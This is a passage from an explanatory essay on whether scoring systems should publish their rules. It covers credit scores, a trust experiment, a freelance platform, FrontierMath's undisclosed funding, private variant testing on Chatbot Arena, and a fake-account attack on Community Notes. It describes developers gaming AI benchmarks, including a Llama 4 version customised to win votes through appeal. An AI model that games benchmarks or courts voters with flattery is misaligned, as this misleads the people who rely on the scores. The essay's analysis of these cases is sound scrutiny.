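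The 48% error for the threshold of 2 also depends on people aiming exactly at the threshold they have guessed. Someone who knows that her guess is rough would probably aim a little higher. If everyone guesses 1.9 but spends up to 0.2 extra to be safe, while never spending more than 2 in total, every deserving person below 1.9 reaches the real threshold. Only those between 1.9 and 2 fail, because they think they already qualify, and the error falls to 0.6%. Caution helps less in the loan data, because applicants there have to guess at six features at once. Ghalme and colleagues found that it closed the gap only when people saw about 1,000 results and spent an extra 10% of the most they were willing to spend.

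A scorer could also adjust for people's guesses if it knew what they were. If people always guess 0.1 too high, it can set the hidden threshold at 1.9. They will then aim for 2, and everyone who deserves to pass will pass. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a scorer who knows exactly how people respond to a hidden rule can learn a good one from data, much as it could with a public rule. They consider this case less realistic, and most scorers would probably struggle to get the information. The easiest way for a scorer to know what people think the rule is would be to publish it.

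### Rules that change over time

People often know an old version of the rule. For instance, a university may have published last year's cutoff scores but not yet this year's. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a scorer who judges people one after another and revises the rule after mistakes. When the rule is hidden, people respond to a weighted average of all earlier rules. The latest one has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. A high γ means that people remember old rules for longer.

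Hiding the rule can provably multiply the bound on the scorer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, because people keep responding to rules that the scorer has dropped. For example, suppose applicants can present themselves in one of two ways. The scorer has long accepted the first, then discovers that it should accept the second, and switches. If the rule is public, the next applicant switches too. If it is hidden and γ is 0.9, the old rule still dominates the average that applicants respond to for seven rounds, so seven deserving applicants in a row could fail. If γ is 0.99, the old rule dominates for 69 rounds.

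Hiding the rule also makes it harder for the scorer to learn from its mistakes. When people know the rule, someone who has no way to pass leaves her record alone, so if the scorer later finds that she deserved to pass, it can learn from her real record. Someone who is guessing may change her record and still fail, which leaves the scorer with only the altered version. The bound on the scorer's mistakes can grow by a factor equal to the largest number of different real records that people could alter into the same one.

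These worst-case bounds assume that some rule would sort everyone correctly if people knew it, and they hold even for the sequence of applicants that causes the most mistakes. An ordinary marketplace with a hidden rule and a γ of 0.9 would not necessarily make ten times as many mistakes. The results do count against changing a hidden rule often to protect it, since the changes confuse deserving people too. One method that Shao and colleagues propose is to revise a hidden rule only after several mistakes, so that people have time to update their beliefs.

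### When publication leads people to improve

In all of these models, any change to a record counts as gaming. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) also allow people to improve. They accept the premise that secrecy works, but still find that a firm can gain by publishing its rule.

In the model, a firm wants to hire talented people but can't observe talent, so it looks at two features. Everyone knows that one is education, which makes people more productive. The other only correlates with talent and is very easy to change. Applicants can't guess what it is, but if the firm publishes the rule, they all acquire the feature and it no longer helps the firm identify talent.

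In an example that fits their assumptions, half of 100 applicants are talented. The hidden feature is present in 80% of the talented applicants and 20% of the rest. A talented employee is worth 16 to the firm, and any other employee is worth 0. Education adds 4 to either value, and it costs a talented applicant 5 and any other applicant 12. The wage is 10.

If the rule is hidden, a talented applicant has an 80% chance of getting the job without education, and that chance is worth 8 to her. Education would leave her with at most 10 − 5 = 5, so she doesn't get it. The firm hires the 50 people who have the hidden feature, 40 of them talented, and makes 640 − 500 = 140. If the rule is public, the feature no longer sets her apart, and education becomes worth its cost to her, though it never is for the others. The firm hires the 50 talented applicants, each now worth 20 to the firm, and makes 500.

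The result depends on how costly education is and who gets it. The following are the firm's profits for different costs of education, with the same values for talent, education and wages.

| Who gets educated if the rule is hidden | Who gets educated if it is public | Profit, hidden | Profit, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 140 | 0 |
| Only the talented | Only the talented | 500 | 500 |
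| Everyone | Everyone | 340 | 200 |
| Nobody | Only the talented | 140 | 500 |
| Nobody | Everyone | 140 | 200 |

If publishing the rule doesn't change who gets educated, the firm loses a useful feature and gets nothing in return. The firm may gain when publication leads more people to get educated. It does in the last row, because education adds 4 to everyone's work. If education added only 3, the firm would make 100 with a public rule and would do better to hide it.

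Wang and colleagues show that a hidden feature can be less worth protecting when it predicts talent well, because talented people have less reason to get educated if the firm can already pick most of them out. In the example, talented applicants go without education if it costs them more than 2. If the feature predicted talent less well, appearing in 70% of talented applicants and 30% of the others, they would go without education only if it cost more than 3.

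Applicants often lose when the firm gains. In the example, the talented applicants end up with 5 instead of an expected 8, and the others end up with nothing instead of 2. Wang and colleagues find that applicants and the firm usually disagree about whether to publish the rule, though both can benefit if education is moderately cheap for everyone and adds enough to productivity.

In the invented marketplace, completed jobs are like education, and quick replies are like the feature that anyone can acquire. If the marketplace published its formula and every seller automated her replies, reliable sellers could stand out only by their ratings and by finishing more jobs. Buyers would benefit, as long as sellers finished more jobs by working harder and not by refusing the difficult ones.

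In March 2026, SCHUFA made its scoring public by introducing a score that people can calculate for themselves (Fiedler, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, 2026). It awards points for twelve criteria and adds them up on a scale from 100 to 999. Early reactions suggest that some of these criteria are closer to Wang and colleagues' second feature than to education. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, analysed complaints in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) and found people who feel forced to plan contracts and changes of provider around the score. One man who regularly compares prices complained that he loses points when he switches provider.

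Staying with an expensive bank doesn't make people more likely to pay their bills, and it leaves them with less money to pay them. If people stay to protect their new score, they are gaming it and losing money. But vzbv selected striking cases and can't say how common they are. There is also little evidence yet on whether publication has made the score less accurate. SCHUFA has reported that only about a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores had adopted the new one, and it expected about half to be using it by the end of 2026.

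## The argument that people should know how they are scored

Many people who want a credit agency or a marketplace to explain its scores would still want this even if publishing the scoring rule didn't change their accuracy. They think that someone whose living depends on a score should be able to dispute it, and that nobody should have to accept a judgement they can't follow. A scorer could satisfy one of these demands without the other.

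The claim about contestability has four premises:

1. Scorers make mistakes about individual people.
2. The scored party is often best placed to notice, because she knows her own history.
3. She can notice only if she knows what the scorer counted and how.
4. When she points out a mistake, someone will correct it.

The claim about legitimacy has two:

1. People have reason to accept a judgement about them only if they can see how the scorer reached it.
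2. People who accept a judgement are more likely to behave as it asks.

Unlike the contestability argument, which depends on scorers making mistakes, the legitimacy argument applies even if every score is right. Its first premise is a moral claim that no experiment can settle, but researchers have tested the second, which is a prediction about behaviour.

### Disputing a score

The seller in the invented marketplace has a score of 80. Suppose a clerk marked five of her 100 jobs as abandoned when she had finished them. Her share of completed jobs should be 95%, not 90%, and her score should be 82.5. She has no reason to suspect an error if the marketplace shows her only the 80, but if it publishes the formula, she can calculate 82.5 from her own records and look for the cause of the difference.

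The score can also be wrong when the records are accurate. Suppose 50 of the 100 messages she received were advertisements, which she ignored, and she answered 40 of the other 50 within an hour. If the marketplace counted only messages from customers, her share of quick replies would be 80%, which would earn her 16 points instead of 8 and raise her score to 88. Looking at her data wouldn't reveal the problem, since she did receive 100 messages and answer 40 of them quickly. She can object only if she knows that the marketplace counts every message.

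American credit law lets people dispute the data behind their scores but not the formula. Citron and Pasquale (2014) explain in *The Scored Society* that a 1970 law allows people to inspect their credit records, demand corrections and add a note to unresolved disputes. A 2003 law made credit bureaus also disclose the score and four "key factors" behind it. But these factors are phrases such as "too many revolving accounts", which often appear even for people with high scores, and the bureau doesn't have to say how much each one mattered. A borrower can't tell whether paying off a debt 60 days overdue would raise her score, or whether using 25% of her credit limit is better than using 15%.

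In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the use of a computer-generated risk score in sentencing. Washington (2017) recounts in *How to Argue with an Algorithm* that the defence called this a violation of due process because nobody could verify the prediction's accuracy. The court allowed the score because the defendant had seen the assessment and could check the information behind it. A defendant in that position can correct a wrong answer about his past, but he can't argue that the formula gives the answer too much weight.

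Due process is the legal principle that a government must give people notice and a chance to be heard before it acts against them. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) applied this principle to automated decisions by government agencies. Some American benefits systems had cut or ended people's payments without explanation, largely because the developers had not built in an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale want scorers to keep such records too, so that people can find out which inferences produced their scores.

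They acknowledge that the constitutional guarantee binds governments and not private credit bureaus, but they extend the principle because scores have great power over people's lives and can help bring about what they predict. A bank charges a borrower with a low score more interest, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. If the low score was a mistake, her default will make it look correct. A scorer can't rely on its own accuracy statistics to catch such errors, which makes objections from the people it scores more valuable. The same could happen to a seller whose score is wrongly low, since she'll get fewer jobs and so fewer chances to show that she is reliable.

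Citron and Pasquale argue that credit scores are often arbitrary, citing a study of 500,000 credit files in which the three main American bureaus gave 29% of people scores that differed by at least 50 points. If the bureaus were trying to measure the same thing, at least one score for each of these people was off by 25 points or more. That is a lot of error, but some of it may come from differences in the bureaus' data, which people can already dispute. The study therefore supports giving borrowers a way to correct their scores more than it supports showing them the formula.

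Citron and Pasquale don't think that gaming justifies secrecy in credit scoring, because most of the behaviour that counts is hard to fake. They concede that incidental indicators lose their value once everyone knows about them. For example, if people knew that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, those most desperate for a loan might be the most likely to make sure they had four. They put the burden of proof on the scorer, but accept that evidence of harm from publicity might justify hiding the formula from the public, though not from regulators or independent experts. The Kenyan experiment provides such evidence for weak proxies such as phone use, but is less relevant to a score that mostly records whether people pay their debts.

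### A trust experiment in Munich

Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024), in *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, tested how transparency affects people's behaviour and their acceptance of a score. They ran the experiment at the Technical University of Munich in 2022 and analysed data from 148 participants, most of them students, after excluding eight who failed an attention check.

The participants played a trust game for money. Two players start each round with 10 units apiece. The first decides how much to send to the second, the experimenters double it, and the second decides how much to return. If the first player sends all 10, the second receives 20 and has to return 15 for both to finish with 15. Whatever amount the first player sends, the second has to return 75% of what he received for both to finish with the same amount.

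Participants played in groups of four, with new random pairs and roles each round. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing, so nobody could plan to keep everything in the final round.

In two of the three conditions, players received a score for how fairly they returned money. Everyone began with 1,000 points and a grade of A, on a scale down to E. A player who returned less than the equal share lost points, at a rate that rose with the amount kept. A player who returned nothing after receiving 20 units lost 38 points. First movers could look up their partner's grade before deciding how much to send.

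With the opaque score, players knew their own grade but not the points behind it. With the transparent score, they also knew their points and the range of points for each grade. The third condition had no scores, only messages reminding players to be fair.

| Result | Reminders only | Opaque score | Transparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money returned | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Amount entrusted, out of 10 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
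| Gap between highest and lowest average earnings in a group, in units per round | 3.97 | 1.84 | 1.26 |
| Players who finished with an A, or would have done | 36% | 31% | Most |

The opaque score made people return more money than the reminders did, but it did not make others more willing to send money. Only the transparent score did both, as a trust benchmark should. Players with the opaque score looked up their partners more often, 71% of the time against 60%, but treated partners with the same grade less consistently. Loefflad and colleagues suggest that people may be uncomfortable acting on a grade when they don't know what produced it.

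Higher trust also raised the players' earnings. Each unit sent creates one more unit for the pair to share, so sending an extra 1.5 units adds about 0.75 units to the average player's earnings in each round. Loefflad and colleagues report a larger gain, from 13.42 units with the opaque score to 14.95 with the transparent one. The 14.95 is hard to reconcile with the amounts people sent, because two players can average at most 15, and only if the first player always sends everything.

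In a survey after the game, people rated the transparent system as more legitimate, more effective and fairer in its procedures. They rated legitimacy by saying whether they agreed with the system's goal, felt obliged to follow it and trusted the institution running it. The result on legitimacy is more informative than the one on procedure, because the procedure questions included how clear the scoring was, and players who had more information about the scoring had an obvious reason to rate it as clearer.

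Under the opaque score, the more trust people lost when their grade dropped, the less effective they considered the system. There were weaker signs that they also found it less legitimate and less fair. Loefflad and colleagues found no such relationship with the transparent score. That fits the idea that people will accept an unfavourable judgement if they can understand it, but most players with a transparent score kept their A, so there were fewer disappointed people and a relationship would have been harder to detect.

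Players who lost their A fared worse under the transparent score. Loefflad and colleagues estimated how much less people sent to a partner with a lower grade than to one with an A, adjusting for players' past experiences and personal characteristics. For a partner with a C, the reduction was about 3.5 units with the opaque score and 6.7 with the transparent one. For a partner with a D, it was 4.7 and 6.4. The same behaviour led to the same grade in both conditions, so players with the transparent score reacted more strongly to similar conduct.

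This harshness probably gave people a stronger incentive to return money, but it would also make mistakes more harmful. The software in Munich recorded every payment correctly. A marketplace sometimes gets its facts wrong, and a seller wrongly given a C would lose more business if buyers had learned to take the score seriously. A scorer that earns people's confidence by explaining its scores therefore has a greater need for a way to correct them.

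Even the players with the transparent score received only hints about the formula for deducting points, so the experiment did not directly compare a public rule with a secret one. But these players did get more detailed feedback. They could see their points fall when they kept too much money, while players with the opaque score saw no change until their grade dropped. The feedback may account for some of the difference in behaviour. If so, a scorer could get part of the benefit without publishing its formula.

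Players also had little opportunity to game the score. It measured the behaviour the experimenters wanted, and a player could protect his score only by returning money, which helped his partner. On average, players who knew the cutoff for an A returned more, though knowing it might have tempted some to keep as much as they could without losing the A. The result would apply best to a benchmark that measures its target directly, and much less well to one that relies on proxies such as how quickly a seller replies.

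The sample is also smaller than it looks, because players in the same group influenced one another and each condition had only 12 to 14 groups. Other research on transparency has had mixed results. Loefflad and colleagues cite work by Kizilcec (2016) suggesting that transparency can reduce trust in an automated system, and by Lee and others (2019) suggesting that its effects depend on how much control people have over the decision.

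### A freelance platform with a secret rating

Freelancers on a real platform have more at stake than students in a laboratory, and more opportunities to game their scores. For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) followed one large platform for more than three years, using interviews, archives and his own observations as a registered user. During this time the platform replaced a rating people largely understood with one they didn't.

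Under the old system, clients rated each project, and projects worth more money counted more. On the Marxist Sociology blog, Rahman writes that this rating was easy to game and that nearly every worker had close to five stars. The platform's matching software had trouble telling workers apart. To solve this, the platform introduced a secret algorithm. It significantly reduced the number of freelancers with top scores, according to *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, a blog post about the study.

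The platform got the wider spread of scores it wanted, but that doesn't show the scores were accurate, since random numbers would also separate one freelancer from another. Rahman studied how workers reacted, not whether the new scores picked out the better ones. The platform also changed the rule when it made it secret, so it's difficult to know how much secrecy contributed to the wider spread. A new public formula might have separated people just as well, at least until they adapted to it. Asking clients more specific questions might have helped too.

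Secrecy doesn't stop workers from pressuring the clients who rate them. Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022) describes research by Cameron and Rahman that included a freelance platform they call FindWork. Some freelancers there demanded five stars before starting a project or offered a discount for a high rating. Others asked a friendly client to split one project into several contracts, each with its own rating. Freelancers interviewed for a study in the Journal of Management Studies said they had accepted lower pay in return for good reviews.

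On the platform with the secret algorithm, some workers' scores fell at the end of a project even though they couldn't find anything that had gone wrong. Other workers' scores rose or stayed the same. When people thought they had worked out the rule, either it changed or another worker's experience contradicted their theory. Even the most successful freelancers couldn't understand the algorithm. In his doctoral dissertation, *Invisible cages*, Rahman (2019) calls the result "superstitious reactivity" because workers changed what they did without ever being able to confirm that it made a difference.

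In the loan simulations of Ghalme and colleagues, secrecy favoured applicants who had seen more results. But Rahman found that top freelancers, who had plenty of results to go on, didn't necessarily have an advantage in working out the algorithm. A rule that keeps changing may be equally baffling to everyone, which makes it harder to game but just as hard to learn from.

Workers mainly reacted either by experimenting to find out what would raise their scores or by doing less on the platform. Rahman found that the choice depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had fallen. According to *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, highly rated freelancers who earned much of their income on the platform tended to experiment if their score had recently dropped, hoping to restore it. If it hadn't, they tried to protect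 it by limiting their activity, for instance by moving clients off the platform as soon as possible.

Rahman's post for Marxist Sociology gives a slightly different account of how workers responded when their scores fell. Those who depended on the platform tried to persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, although the platform could suspend them for it. Those who didn't depend on it looked for other sources of freelance work, with limited success because no other platform offered the same access to clients. The two accounts disagree about what dependent workers did, though some may well have tried both responses.

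Either way, the secret rule hurt the platform, which earned no money and got no information from work that clients and freelancers arranged privately. Scores become less informative if good workers avoid the jobs the platform would judge them on.

Rahman had no comparison group, so a public formula might have caused similar anger if it had lowered as many scores. But it would at least have told people what to work on. In Munich, players knew that fairness was the goal, and those with a transparent score came closest to it. Rahman's freelancers experienced their score as a form of control, but couldn't do what it rewarded because they didn't know what that was. How serious a failure this is depends on what the score is for. Rahman thinks platforms mainly want to direct clients to the best workers, not to help the others improve.

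### Appeals and explanations

The freelancers Rahman studied had no way to appeal their ratings and couldn't find out more about how the algorithm rated them. In his book *Inside the Invisible Cage*, Rahman argues that the problem is wider, because companies can use algorithms to change the rules for workers without notice, explanation or recourse.

Publishing the formula would have fixed only part of this. A freelancer who received a spiteful review could have calculated how many points she lost, but the review would still have counted. On the platforms that Cameron and Rahman studied, workers could dispute a low rating, but Kellogg Insight reports that disputes were unlikely to change it. Disclosure without an appeal still helps people plan and lets them criticise the rule in public, but it does little for someone whose own score is wrong, because the last premise of the contestability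 argument fails.

A formal right to complain may not be enough either. Under American lending rules, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it scored. Citron and Pasquale found few lawsuits over this, which they attribute to legal costs that usually exceed the money at stake. A marketplace seller who wants 2.5 points back needs a free process that takes minutes.

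Some appeals can work even when the rule is secret. If the seller asks the marketplace to check her score, an employee who knows the formula can go through her jobs and find the five the clerk got wrong. Citron and Pasquale suggest something similar for credit scores, with neutral experts examining the audit trail under a duty of confidentiality. But the seller first has to suspect something is wrong. She also wouldn't think to mention the advertisements in her inbox unless she knew messages counted.

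A person who mainly wants to know what to do next may have little use for the formula. Citron and Pasquale imagine a woman with a bill that is 30 days overdue. She can pay it now with a payday loan at a very high interest rate, or work overtime and pay it in 40 days. The loan might be worth it if letting the bill go past 60 days would take 100 points off her credit score, but almost certainly not if it would take off five. She would have trouble finding the answer in a formula with hundreds of variables.

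Citron and Pasquale propose a tool that would let people try out changes to their credit history and see the effect on their score. Canada's immigration service had a similar online test for people who hoped to become permanent residents. Applicants could see how much learning French or getting a graduate degree would help. Some people over 60 would find that they couldn't get enough points whatever they did, which is discouraging but useful to know before paying for a course. Credit formulas change too often for exact forecasts, so Citron and Pasquale suggest running each scenario through old versions of the formula, such as those in use on three past dates.

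Such a tool may reveal more than the scorer intends. A seller who guessed that the invented marketplace adds up three weighted indicators could change one at a time and know every weight after three tries. For a rule that simple, offering the tool amounts to publishing the formula. Reconstructing a credit score with hundreds of variables would take much more work, and the people willing to do it are probably not the ones deciding whether to take out a payday loan.

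The scorer could instead give each person specific reasons for her score. "Slow replies" would be as unhelpful to the seller as "late payment" is to a borrower. Telling her that she answered 40 of 100 messages within an hour and lost 12 points as a result would be more useful. She could then object that half of the messages were advertisements, or she could install automatic replies.

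## Checking the scorer

A seller who receives a full explanation of her score can check the marketplace's arithmetic only for her own score. Suppose the marketplace sells advertising and secretly adds 5 points to the score of every seller who buys it. The seller with 80 points would find that her completed jobs, ratings and replies account for all 80, but she couldn't discover that a rival ranked above her at 83 had earned only 78.

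The auditability argument for publishing the rule is that a secret rule hides the scorer's conduct as well as the formula, so outsiders can't see its mistakes, favouritism or conflicts of interest. A marketplace may sincerely believe that secrecy prevents gaming, but it would give the same reason if it were selling higher scores.

Much of the information needed to check a scorer doesn't help sellers game the benchmark. Sellers can't raise their scores by learning who paid for the benchmark, who saw the test items beforehand, how many attempts each party had or how often the score is wrong. A scorer can disclose all of this and still keep its scoring weights secret.

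### Using errors to decide what to disclose

In 2026, Cofone and Strandburg proposed a legal test based on the auditability argument. They treat anyone who designs a scoring system that affects people's rights as an agent of the public, meaning someone who is supposed to act in the public's interest. Agents whose work is hard to observe may put in too little effort, or prevent only the mistakes that people notice. For example, people usually notice when a released defendant reoffends, but few notice when a defendant stays in jail unnecessarily. Because secrecy benefits an agent who has done careless work, Cofone and Strandburg think regulators shouldn't accept claims that disclosure would allow gaming or reveal trade secrets without checking them.

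Their test starts with the scorer's error profile, meaning how often it errs in each direction and how its errors are distributed across groups. Publishing these figures doesn't help anyone game the rule. If the errors are heavily skewed in one direction or mostly affect one group, the law should presume that the scorer must disclose more, unless the scorer can justify the pattern. If it can't, a regulator can still limit further disclosure to certain parts of the rule or to an oversight body.

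Suppose the marketplace recommends sellers above a cutoff, and 800 of its 1,000 sellers are reliable. It wrongly rejects 120 of the reliable sellers (15%) and wrongly recommends 4 of the 200 unreliable ones (2%). It has an obvious motive to err in this direction, because buyers complain about bad sellers but not about good ones they never saw. Suppose also that 400 of the reliable sellers live overseas, and 100 of the 120 wrongly rejected are among them. The marketplace then wrongly rejects 25% of reliable overseas sellers but only 5% of reliable domestic ones. When it tries to justify this gap, it might notice that its reply indicator penalises sellers who are asleep when their customers write.

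The test works only if someone can find out who was reliable. Rejected sellers, like borrowers with wrongly low credit scores, get little chance to prove the scorer wrong, so the marketplace's records will probably understate the 15%. The scorer would also usually calculate the error rates itself. The case for treating private firms as agents of the public is strongest in fields such as credit, housing and employment, where the law already restricts how firms make decisions, and weaker for a company that ranks chatbots.

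AI benchmarks also rarely have an independent record of which models proved trustworthy. Outsiders can still compare how the scorer treats different developers, and in two prominent cases this comparison revealed more than the scoring formula would have.

### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test language models. It measures ability, not trustworthiness, but a safety test could have the same conflict of interest. Its public scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, but Epoch keeps almost all the problems private.

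When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't disclose that OpenAI, whose models it would be testing, had paid for the benchmark. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before revealing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model that December. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement.

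In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding, and Epoch published the details. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see the statements and solutions of 250, and would get only the statements of the other 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

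Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said in a reply to the LessWrong post that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by building several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used the data to guide the development of o3, but outsiders had no way to check this.

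The 50 held-back problems are meant to provide such a check. If a model does much better on the 250 problems OpenAI has in full than on the other 50, access probably helped. But the set was not ready when OpenAI presented o3. *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, links to a statement from Epoch that it did not yet exist. The set is also so small that only a large advantage would show up. For a model that solves about half the problems, the gap between the two scores has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. And a company that has the problem statements could pay mathematicians to solve them.

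Epoch AI promised that in future it would tell contributors and the public about funding and data access from the start. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current page for the hardest problems, now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and still has exclusive access to part of it.

The same page reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. A model can lose a point for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, and most developers can't object because they can't see the key, although OpenAI could see much of it. Public tests have errors too, but more people can look for them.

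### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each AI model a score s such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)).

A lead of 50 points, for example, means winning about 57% of the time.

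Developers can enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, see how they score and decide which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 private models from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The startup Reka had one and academic laboratories had none. Meta's total was 43 with Arena's separate vision leaderboard included. The paper reports that after the 27 private tests, Meta made one model public, which ranked second.

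Choosing the best of many models inflates the result, even if the models are equally good, because top scores are usually partly luck. If 27 identical models each have a score with a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Votes collected after release dilute this error, which falls to about 2 points once there are nine new votes for every old one.

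The operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputing several of the findings.

| Subject | *The Leaderboard Illusion* | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | About 50 points from 20 variants in a simulation; a summary in the same paper gives 100 points from 10 | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero with new votes; the simulation's spread was arbitrary |
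| Who could test privately | A few preferred companies; others apparently didn't know they could | Any developer, under a policy public since March 2024; Cohere tested 9 models, more than OpenAI or xAI |
| Two identical models | Scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between | The margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary noise |
| Share of open models | 8.8% for open-source models | 40.9%, counting models such as Llama whose weights are public |
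| Training on Arena data | A relative gain of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a related test | ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't carry over |

LMArena is right that the simulation can't establish the size of the gain, since the result depends on how much the simulated models differ. It is also right about the identical models, although a company exploits noise when it enters the same model twice and keeps the higher score. Its reply on access is less convincing. It promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy didn't make this clear.

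Collecting new votes removes the luck from a score, but a developer still benefits from having picked the variant that voters like best. LMArena considers this good, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That selection improves the model if voters prefer better answers, but it is gaming if they reward charm or flattery. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to people. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly released version to the leaderboard and published more than 2,000 of the battles for review.

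*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found large differences in how much data companies received. OpenAI got an estimated 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Arena had stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, compared with 47 that it officially listed as retired. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that large companies have more of them.

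Arena's explanation may well be true. In Cofone and Strandburg's terms, the figures are a disparity between groups that calls for an explanation, not proof of favouritism. But Arena offered its explanation after outsiders had spent months collecting data from its site. Both sides also had something at stake. The experiments in *The Leaderboard Illusion* used models from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena has taken money from companies it ranks, according to TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, which put Arena's value at $1.7 billion in 2026.

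Arena has since changed some of its practices. Under the April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also lists all retired models publicly, logs changes to its method and publishes its ranking code. Developers can still test many variants privately and withdraw them. Arena releases only part of its data, though it says anyone can use what it publishes to audit the leaderboard. Readers can't tell whether the developer of the first-place model tried one version or forty. Publishing that number would help them judge the score without helping anyone game it.

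### Community Notes, where anyone can rerun the scores

The social network X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes, its system for adding corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X says it makes the code and data public so that anyone can audit the system.

A simple majority isn't enough for X to display a note, because one political camp could then outvote the other. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain how the algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

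μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

μ is the average rating, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, is a single number that usually corresponds to left or right in politics, and f_n is the note's slant. The part of the rating that these terms don't account for goes into i_n, the note's own score. The algorithm estimates all of these from the pattern of ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. Under the basic criterion described in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a note appears if its score is above 0.4 and its slant is less than 0.5 in either direction.

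Suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for every rater, and ignore the penalty that keeps the estimates small. Ten raters have a viewpoint of +0.5 and ten have −0.5. If all 20 rate a note 1, ratings don't vary with viewpoint, and the note scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the first ten rate it 1 and the others rate it 0, the best-fitting line passes through 0.5 at viewpoint 0, so the note scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and stays hidden. Adding a hundred more raters at +0.5 who also rate it 1 wouldn't change the line, so the note would still score 0.2.

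Publishing the data lets outsiders discover things the scorer might not disclose. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran the code on about 184 million ratings from 2021 to 2025. They found that 20% of raters produced about 80% of the ratings, and the most active raters were the most politically one-sided. When they deleted the ratings of the ten most active people, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) no longer qualified for display.

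That is a surprising amount of influence for ten people out of 1.3 million, but it doesn't show that they misused it. Some notes would disappear if the same number of ratings were deleted at random. Nudo and colleagues also had to make old notes eligible for rescoring, which X doesn't do, and couldn't reproduce everything X does in practice. Others can check their work too, which is an advantage. For example, they describe 10,000 raters as about 0.007% of the total, but their figures imply about 0.8%.

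Selvam and colleagues looked for ways to exploit the openness. An attacker could create several accounts and have each rate ordinary notes as a person on the left or the right would. Once the algorithm had placed the accounts on opposite sides, they would all rate the same bad note as helpful, which would look like agreement across the political divide. X releases its data after 48 hours, and that data is enough to train a model that predicts a note's score and slant from its text. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 notes ended up with viewpoints ranging from −0.4 to 0.4.

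Among notes in the lower half by score, fewer than ten such ratings could lift as many as 10.7% of them above the threshold, assuming fake accounts with viewpoints anywhere from −1 to 1. With the range the simulated accounts actually achieved, the figure is 7%. They also found an unintended flaw. If a note's supporters all sit on one side, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on the same side can tilt the line and raise the note's score.

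Selvam and colleagues estimated that lifting one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify ten accounts. Preparing the notes for the prediction model would cost at most $20, and X couldn't raise that cost much without giving up its open data. Instead, X now calculates a second score using only ratings from people it asked to rate the note, and doesn't display the note if the two scores differ too much. If it asked a random 1% of raters, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so this was not an independent audit, but the defence is in X's public code, so other researchers can test it.

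The estimate also leaves out some of X's safeguards, such as checks for accounts that always vote together. A real attack would probably cost more, especially if someone reused the accounts.

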